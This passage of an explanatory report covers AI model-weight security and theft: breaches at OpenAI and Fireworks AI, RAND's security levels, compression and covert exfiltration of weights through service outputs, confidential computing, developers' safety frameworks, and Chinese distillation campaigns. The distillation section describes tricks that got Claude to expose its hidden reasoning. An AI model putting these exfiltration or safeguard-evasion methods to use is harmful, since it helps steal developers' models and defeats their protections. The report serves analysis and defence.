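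The second reason is weak, because the FBI can draw on intelligence about a hacker's identity that a company doesn't have. OpenAI may well have been right about the hacker, but no outsider has seen the evidence. Engineers' conversations can also be valuable, because people explain in them which ideas failed and why. A rival would otherwise have to find this out at its own expense.

The breach led to an argument inside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed him for raising security concerns, and it disputed his description of its security.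 In the only public account of the hacker's identity, he acted alone, so the breach doesn't settle the argument about China. But it showed that an outsider of no known importance could read what OpenAI's researchers told each other.

### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026 and hired the security company Palo Alto Networks to investigate. The investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money. The group had stolen billing information and credentials, which let a person or program log in to a system.

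The second break-in began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the company and ran their own job. They gained access to internal data, invoices, datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data.

The incident also affected companies that used Fireworks. Notion, which makes software for organising notes and documents, used it to run open-weight models and to sort information about how customers used AI. Notion learned of the incident on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have seen Notion's customer data, which may have included information from people who had never heard of Fireworks.

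Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider wave of LLM-jacking, the theft of AI access. One victim incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The unauthorised job on Fireworks' machines fits this explanation but would also fit others. Nobody has publicly linked either breach to a state.

A state could still take the same route. Frontier developers also depend on suppliers, which may be easier to break into than the developers themselves. Some LLM-jacking groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access over to others, so a government could buy it. Greig's list of what the intruders reached does not include model weights. The open-weight models that Fireworks runs would hardly be worth stealing, but a version that a customer had privately improved might be.

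### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

Nobody has publicly shown that a state has stolen an AI model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none was confirmed in the Ding trial or the Fireworks breaches. Such a theft may still have happened without being detected or disclosed.

There are some good reasons to believe that no intelligence service has stolen the weights of a large model. The weights are too big to smuggle out through a note-taking app. An intelligence service whose country can use open-weight models and distillation might reasonably decide that the remaining advantage of stealing a model isn't worth the risk. And if it did steal one, any of the people who ran the model might reveal the theft.

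The cases above give reason to doubt that the public would hear about a state's theft of model weights. Google took 19 months to discover Ding, who stole documents without much cunning, and the break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the newspapers for more than a year. The public heard of Ding because he was arrested, of the OpenAI hacker because people talked to a journalist, and of the Fireworks breaches because customers had to be warned. A state's theft of weights might lead to no arrest, leak or warning. The hackers would be in another country, and a model's weights needn't contain any customer's records. The victim might stay silent to protect its reputation, and its government might prefer silence too, so that the thieves wouldn't learn what it knew.

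The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of such a theft at 20%. If half of all such thefts became public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 11%. If only one in ten did, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These figures are invented, but the second assumption seems closer to the truth for a capable intelligence service.

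The silence is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe, and it is not evidence that someone has taken them. People who claim that China must already have them are arguing from what Chinese spies could do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Waiting carries a further risk with stolen weights because the owner can't get every copy back.

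### Vetting staff

After a case like Ding's, a company may be tempted to look harder at employees from China. There is an argument for this beyond mere prejudice. China's government can pay people for what they know, and it can pressure relatives who live under its rule. Most employees of American AI companies have no relatives it could pressure this way.

But a check on Ding's background in 2019 would probably have found nothing. He had lived in the United States for nine years and worked at several other technology companies, and prosecutors alleged no theft before May 2022. His behaviour gave him away, or should have: the uploads, an undeclared second job, and the use of his badge at the office while he was in Beijing. Google could have looked for all of these without knowing where anyone was born. A check on nationality would also miss a native-born citizen whom a foreign service had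 bribed or blackmailed.

If five of 10,000 foreign-born researchers worked for a foreign government, a screening process that caught 80% of spies and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else would catch four spies and flag about 200 innocent people. Real screening may be more or less accurate than this, but whenever spies are rare, most of the people flagged will be innocent.

People who object to such suspicion can cite two court cases. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records Judge Chhabria's remark in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, but he didn't think this was enough to dismiss the charges. He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026). Anming Hu,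 a scientist whose case did not involve AI, was treated worse. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving NASA over research grants, but a judge found no evidence that he had intended to and acquitted him. His lawyer told Times Higher Education, in *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, that the FBI had gone looking for Chinese espionage and "concocted a crime". The claim comes from a defence lawyer, but the judge's finding makes it hard to dismiss.

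Suspicion of staff can also cause a company to lose more or less what it wanted to protect. A researcher who feels unwelcome in California may take a job in Shanghai, where a talent programme offers a salary and a laboratory. If he leaves every document behind, he breaks no law, but he still takes years of experience with him.

The fear of seeming prejudiced can do harm too. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI's human resources staff had called it racist to worry about Chinese espionage. This is his side of a bitter dispute. If he is right, the staff confused worry about China's government with an accusation against people from China, many of whom left partly to get away from that government.

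Vetting makes most sense for the few people who can copy a model's weights or change its training code, regardless of their citizenship. The company should repeat it for as long as they have that access, because an employee's loyalties and finances can change. Ding had been at Google for three years before he uploaded anything. The company should also ask about outside jobs and verify some of the answers. Ding's contract already forbade him to work for a competing business, but he didn't tell Google about his outside work.

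## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Vetting can stop some dishonest employees, but an intelligence service has many other ways to reach a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), introduced a commonly used scale for the defences. It runs from Security Level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They concluded that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that the necessary work might take about five years.

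RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than an AI company's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's design, and they can remember it when they leave. The weights are terabytes of numbers, too many to memorise, and most people who use a model never need to read them directly.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security officials, and compiled 38 routes a thief could take. They kept a route on the list if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation using each route was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences.

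Many of the high scores went to ordinary methods. Tricking an employee scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for criminal syndicates. Bribery scored 4 for syndicates and 5 for top-priority state operations. Other methods are realistic only for states. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for syndicates and 5 for top-priority state operations, and an armed break-in scored 1 and 4 for the same two groups. The experts gave the best attackers a 4 even for getting into a network with no connection to the outside world.

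A company that spends a great deal on securing its servers can still be breached through outdated software on an employee's personal computer. One of the report's examples is LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The attackers started with a flaw in an employee's media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about criminals but disagreed about states, as one would expect when states keep their best methods secret. Nevo and colleagues suspect that the scores are too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the big state operations they knew about had never become public.

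### Five kinds of attacker

Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by staff, time and money, and defined each security level by the class it should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of a typical operation | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard security products, access controls, basic staff training |
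| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, records of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Strict control of access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
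| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, belongs in the third class, which includes both insiders and syndicates. Nevo and colleagues group the two because stopping them costs about the same. An insider has far less money than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. SL2 does not cover insiders.

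The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A company choosing between SL4 and SL5 is therefore guessing how high a priority it is for a foreign government. The leading AI developers are probably fairly high priorities already, and will become higher ones if their models become much more useful to armies and spies.

The definition of SL5 is also weaker than the others. A system at one of the lower levels "can likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, but for SL5 RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim it would thwart most of them. Some of the experts thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation, while others thought SL3 would be enough against anyone. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some called unnecessary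 or impractical.

### Why the top level could take years

A company can buy most of what it needs for SL1, but some of what it needs for SL5 did not exist in 2024. Customers reach a model through the internet, and RAND judged that the products and methods then on sale could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND wanted separate networks for training and research, and new hardware that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights.

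These protections take a long time to put in place. Chip makers choose security features years before a chip goes on sale, so a customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation. A data centre with shielded rooms and its own guarded network has to be designed that way from the start. An AI company also needs staff who have dealt with foreign intelligence services, and most such people work for governments.

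Nevo and colleagues also listed urgent measures that a company could mostly finish in about a year: gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, letting fewer people use them, watching for insider threats, and hiring outsiders to attack the company as a real enemy would. These measures would not stop a top-priority state operation, but they would make theft harder for other attackers.

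### How long it takes to send a model

A thief who breaks in over the network has to send the weights out through some connection. A model with one trillion weights of two bytes each would fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending that much data takes about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second, but less than four and a half hours at a gigabit a second.

A developer can gain time to catch a thief by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The limit works best in hardware, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

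Both sides are partly right, because a popular service has to send out a lot of data. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the developer sends about 24 trillion bits a day, which is more than the whole trillion-weight model. Even if the limit were just high enough to serve those customers, a thief who took over the entire flow could copy the model out in well under a day. The developer therefore also has to check that outgoing data looks like answers to customers. On a research network without customers, the limit can be much lower.

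Limits on outgoing data protect only large files. A page of notes on a new training method is a few kilobytes and would pass through the same 10-megabit connection in a few milliseconds.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Compressing the file sixteenfold would cut the thief's transfer time from 18.5 days to about 28 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compression this aggressive is realistic. Developers usually compress models by no more than about four times, because the compressed model still has to run well. A thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later on his own computers.

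The method divides the weights of each layer into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a shared list of patterns. It then does the same with the errors that remain, up to four times. The thief sends only the lists and the number identifying each chosen pattern. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds an approximate copy of the weights and trains it for a while on ordinary text.

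Brown and colleagues first tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They shrank each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, a reduction of about fourteenfold that they round up to sixteen. After the repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, down from 56.5% before compression. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same repair, no better than guessing, so the abilities came from the compressed weights and not from the extra training.

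A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and it lost five points even at three bits. But it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment doesn't show whether its size or the shorter repair caused the worse result.

The paper also suggests that a thief might compress the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 by 160 times, to a tenth of a bit per weight. This is doubtful because Brown and colleagues measured how far the compressed weights were from the originals, but did not run the full tests on the resulting model. A small error may only mean that the weights were small to begin with. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, storing them at a tenth of a bit each could remove at most 13% of the squared error that comes from replacing them all with their average. Real weights have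 some structure, so they can be compressed better than that, but probably not well enough to justify the claim without a test.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion weights from a service. They assume the thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights. He hides pieces of them in normal-looking answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts, where stolen data makes up a tenth of the output, and has a 0.1% chance of being caught each day. If the service sends only text, the theft takes about 16 years, and he would almost certainly be caught first. If he compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, it takes about six months, and he has an 83% chance of success. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days.

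These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Compression by 32 times leaves half a bit per weight, and the small model had already lost eight points on the test at slightly more than half a bit. Brown and colleagues also assume that the chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief moves, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Still, a developer should not assume that a thief will need to send the full-sized file.

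They tested three defences:

1. **Training the model to resist compression.** The developer adds a penalty during training that makes the weights less alike, so that a short list of patterns fits them less well. This made the file only 3% to 10% more costly to compress.
2. **Changing the weights while the thief is copying them.** The developer keeps altering the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same but a piece copied on Monday no longer fits a piece copied on Tuesday. A thief can undo part of this with standard mathematics. The researchers cheaply recovered one layer this way, but had much more trouble with a whole model.
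3. **Hiding a watermark in the weights.** The developer makes tiny changes to the weights of a layer that record where and when a copy was made. This took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the mark survived a short period of further training.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is cheap and works fairly well. It can help a company identify which server leaked and prove that a model is stolen, but it doesn't stop the theft. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it, and heavy compression might damage it too. It would also do little against a foreign government that runs the model in secret, because nobody outside could inspect the weights.

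### Confidential computing and sealed modules

A company can encrypt weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but a normal chip has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment can read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. Before it receives the key, the chip has to prove with a digital signature that it is genuine and is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step in protecting weights, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

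Confidential computing protects the weights from the owner of the building and from a hacker who has taken over the host computer, but not from a flaw in the approved software, which has to read the weights to do its job. In November 2026 an attacker used such a flaw against NEAR AI, a company that runs AI models for customers and offers a confidential mode. The flaw was in SGLang, a free program that runs models, and it let the attacker run code inside one of the company's servers. The Block reports that on 8 November the attacker could have watched customers' requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them.

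The damage was small. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and got into 18 AI agents on an older system without confidential computing. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored private chats or uploaded files. The company said that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerabilities in the software running inside the environment. The attacker seems to have wanted users' data, but someone with the same access to a closed model's server could try to steal the weights, because the program that answers requests has to load them.

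Current chips have other security gaps. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, so an attacker who defeats that processor can weaken the chip's overall security. Chip makers also don't guarantee protection against physical attacks. Several permitted operations might together leak information, even if each is harmless alone.

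A stricter approach would lock the weights inside a device that has no command for giving them out. Banks protect encryption keys this way, in sealed boxes called hardware security modules. A bank's computer sends the box a document to sign, and the box returns the signature but never the key. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI models. These devices would take in questions and return answers. An attacker who took over every computer around the device could use the model but couldn't copy its weights.

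An encryption key is tiny, but a frontier model needs many chips working together, so the sealed box might have to be as big as a cabinet. Researchers who want to study or retrain the model would also need another way to reach its weights, and a thief would target that route instead. A rival could still use the device's answers for distillation. The buyer would have to trust the factory that made the device, and a state with the device in its own laboratory might eventually open it.

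### What the developers have promised

Many AI companies have published frameworks describing the safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these for the organisation SaferAI on 65 criteria. The two most relevant here are whether a company says how secure a model must be and whether it says what it will do to get there.

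The five best-known American developers gave very different answers:

- **Google DeepMind** referred to the RAND levels by name and gave reasons for the level it matched to each dangerous ability. This is the easiest promise to compare with the table above. But at least some of the text only recommends stronger security.
- **Anthropic** described its measures for less dangerous models in detail, and its measures for the next level only as results it hoped to achieve. It did not define the security it would need for the level after that.
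- **OpenAI** gave details for models with "High" capability but not for the more dangerous "Critical" ones, and declined to say how much security would be enough.
- **Meta** promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts, and said little about other measures.
- **xAI** said that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and did not say what they were.

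Only Google DeepMind's promise corresponds directly to a class of attacker. G42, an Emirati company, was clearer than any of the five about states. It said that at a certain level of capability, even a state-sponsored group should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. This is very ambitious, given that RAND thought nobody could keep such a promise against the best attackers in 2024.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they wrote, so a company with good security but a vague document would score badly. Amazon scored highest for security measures, with nearly three pages of detail that named its encryption standards. A company might also be vague deliberately, to avoid telling attackers where its defences end. But a government deciding whether to rely on that company learns little from a promise of "appropriate" security.

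Companies weakened some of the promises when they revised their frameworks, often without explanation. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had reserved the option to relax their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

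These exceptions make some sense, because securing a model achieves little if a rival has already published an equally capable one. But each company can use the others to justify weaker security, and standards can then fall to those of the least careful developer without anyone choosing this.

### The attempt to specify SL5

In March 2025 a group of engineers and security specialists set up the SL5 Task Force to work out what the highest level would require in practice. It had about 40 members that May, according to a talk by its co-leader (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*), and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't mean that they endorse the result or that their companies will adopt it.

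The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, therefore covers the work that takes longest. Developers would train their models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, which would run only tested and signed programs. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if every other defence failed. Staff would need deeper vetting for more sensitive work and have to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas.

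The draft would make some current practices very difficult. Each weight enclave would have to be in one building, and anything too big for its outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. Developers might then be unable to train a single model across several distant data centres, because the sites need to exchange huge amounts of data during training. The task force is asking for ideas about this, and it also doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without access to government information.

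The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* cites predictions that AI could match people in all areas within one to three years. If those predictions are right, the most valuable models might arrive before anyone can protect them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level sooner.

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). A law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), links it to the Trump administration's call for high-security standards. The agenda for a workshop at NIST (2026) includes a talk on the SL5 draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard may be more useful in the near future, because a company that hasn't reached SL3 has little reason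 to worry about SL5 yet.

### Is the protection worth its cost?

Security slows research down. Scientists work best when they can try an idea on a real model the same afternoon, and SL4 and SL5 would require approvals, separate networks and locked rooms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a company may also hesitate to shut down its machines after a suspected break-in, because the lost computing time is expensive.

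RAND replies that better tools can remove much of the inconvenience. Most researchers need to use the weights but not copy them, and a well-designed program can let them do so while preventing copying. The task force also wants developers to prepare for SL5 now and turn it on only when they need it, which postpones most of the disruption but not the cost of the buildings.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and security slows it by 10%, so it loses a little over one month of its lead each year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worth having when the theft it prevents had more than a one-in-five chance of happening that year. A developer that cares only about its lead might reasonably refuse the security. A government that also fears what the thief would do with the model should accept a lower threshold.

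Another objection is that stealing a model gains little when anyone can download one that is only months behind the best. This is a good argument against protecting every model at SL5. Nevo and colleagues agree that the right level depends partly on whether similar abilities are available elsewhere. The objection is weaker for a model that a company withholds because it is unusually good at hacking or AI research. The task force has this kind of model in mind, since one that speeds up research could help a thief widen their lead over everyone else.

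A short gap also makes the defender's job easier, because the weights don't have to stay secret for decades the way a nuclear weapon's design does. If limits on outgoing data make a theft take a year, the thief will have a model no better than one he could download by then.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies assess their own security. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check on whether their security was good enough, and neither did so fully. Anthropic's yearly outside review covered whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures worked. RAND didn't intend its levels as a formal standard, so a company that claims to have reached SL3 may have interpreted the list generously.

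Inspectors need to be chosen carefully and their findings kept secret because, as companies can point out, they are one more group of people who know where the weak points are. Banks and weapons makers manage to do both. The law also provides a little pressure. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, but this rewards vague promises, because it is hard to show that a company has broken them.

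Tests of security become less reliable at the higher levels. A company can fairly test SL3 by hiring ten skilled hackers for several months to see whether they reach the weights. An equivalent test of SL5 would take 1,000 people with secret methods and a budget of a billion dollars, and nobody can hire such a team. People in intelligence services come closest to knowing whether SL5 security would work, so a developer that wants a serious answer will probably need its government's help.

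## Chinese companies' distillation of American models

Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. American companies and government agencies have accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The evidence that this happened is fairly good, but the evidence that the Chinese government was involved is much weaker. Nobody has shown publicly how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

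### How to copy a model through its answers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China. A Chinese company that wants Claude's answers therefore needs accounts that seem to belong to someone else, and a grey market supplies them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the supply chain. Some traders register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or fake identity documents. If those don't work, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the identity checks in person. Proxy servers called "transfer stations" then use the accounts to send requests to the American company and hide where they came from.

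Many of the buyers are students, professors and programmers who aren't copying models and only want to use a good one for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Sellers can charge so little partly because they use free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people, and sell records of their customers' conversations. A company that wants to copy a model can hide among these users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed requests for copying a model with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

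Next, the copier chooses its prompts. It picks a skill, such as fixing software, and sends the model thousands of variations on the same kind of task. A single request to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step is usually harmless, but the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts looks suspicious.

Copiers especially want the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its final answer, because it teaches the student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic hides the full working from users and returns a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with Alibaba got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference,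 opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

The copier then throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

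loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

Here p(t₁) is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, p(t₂) is the probability it gave to the second token given the first, and so on. A token the student gave a 10% probability adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds only about 0.1. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose. An outsider usually sees only the chosen tokens, so the student learns less from each answer.

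A company can also use another company's model to grade its own model's responses, then train its own model to produce responses that score well. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude this way.

Some copying is small-scale and public. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation.

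### What the copier gets

Distillation gives the copier its own model with some of the teacher's skills, but not the teacher's weights, its training code, or any skill the copier's queries didn't cover. The copier also needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. Whenever the teacher improves, the copier has to query it again to keep up. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

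But the answers are cheap. If a copier collected 150 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, they would cost $4.5 million, excluding the cost of the prompts and any grey-market discount. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch, much of which is spent finding out what works.

Anthropic argues that the copies are also more dangerous, because Claude's safeguards don't transfer to them. This is plausible, since a company copying Claude has little reason to collect its refusals, though it could add its own safeguards. Anthropic also says that, in its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

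### The accusations in order

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled some of the best American ones. In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News International. The Taipei Times (2026) noted that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had apparently not ended it. Also in February, Google reported an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

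On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

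The White House made its own accusation against China on 23 April. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, says the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

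On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks. The warning named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu).

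In a report two days later, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone and added Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list of companies. The report also covered a Russia-linked spying campaign.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of how hard the copiers worked each account.

| Campaign against Claude | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
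|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Not stated | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270, or 13 a day |
| Alibaba, reported in June | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Z.ai's extraction of reasoning, June | 10 days | 771,000 | 273 | 2,800, or 280 a day |
| Moonshot's redirected customers | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56, or 6 a day |
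| Alibaba's busiest day | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |

On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account made more requests than the average account in the February report made during its entire campaign. Dividing the full 151 million requests by that day's 3,500 accounts would overstate the average per account for Alibaba's whole campaign, because Alibaba used other accounts on other days. One of its two pools held nearly 5,000 accounts.

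Alibaba's traffic also seems to have grown after Anthropic complained. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the June letter are included in the later count, at least 122 million came in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is more than 2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Part of the increase may be traffic that Anthropic had missed when it wrote the letter.

Moonshot, by contrast, made only about six exchanges per account per day. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with programmers who used its models through certain coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their conversations to Claude. A company that does this gets a huge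 variety of realistic prompts without having to invent any, and its traffic looks like ordinary use because real customers wrote the prompts.

The number of exchanges per account is a poor test for distillation on its own. An honest programmer may also generate hundreds in a day, because an AI agent sends many requests for a single task.

### How far to trust the accusers

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, some of which give away models that do much the same work. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and used the February accusations to argue for them. It bases its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and other records that outsiders can't inspect. The agencies' support is not fully independent, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

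Some of the details would be hard to explain innocently, though. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public plans. It also says it traced some requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, reported similar campaigns. All three may be exaggerating the damage, but they probably didn't invent the traffic.

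### Is it a state campaign?

The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is the weakest form of state involvement, well short of ordering or supporting the campaigns. By September 2026 the government was almost certainly aware, because Anthropic had named three of the companies in February and American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to NDTV.

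The agencies might have gone further and accused the Chinese government of tolerating the fraud if it could have stopped it. The Reuters investigation also found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for China's manufacturers, but encouraging distillation does not necessarily mean encouraging anyone to do it with stolen credit cards.

The best evidence that the Chinese state did not direct these campaigns is the sensitive data that the companies exposed to Anthropic. Anthropic found that the requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude included surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic thinks the user probably had ties to the Chinese army. DeepSeek forwarded work on a case management system for a Chinese police force, as well as working passwords for a Russian government database.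 A Chinese official supervising these campaigns would be very unlikely to let an American company receive all this. The companies more likely acted for their own benefit, without telling anyone.

### Errors in the advisory

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is based. Most of the 12 did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out the following month, and Grok 4, which came out in July.

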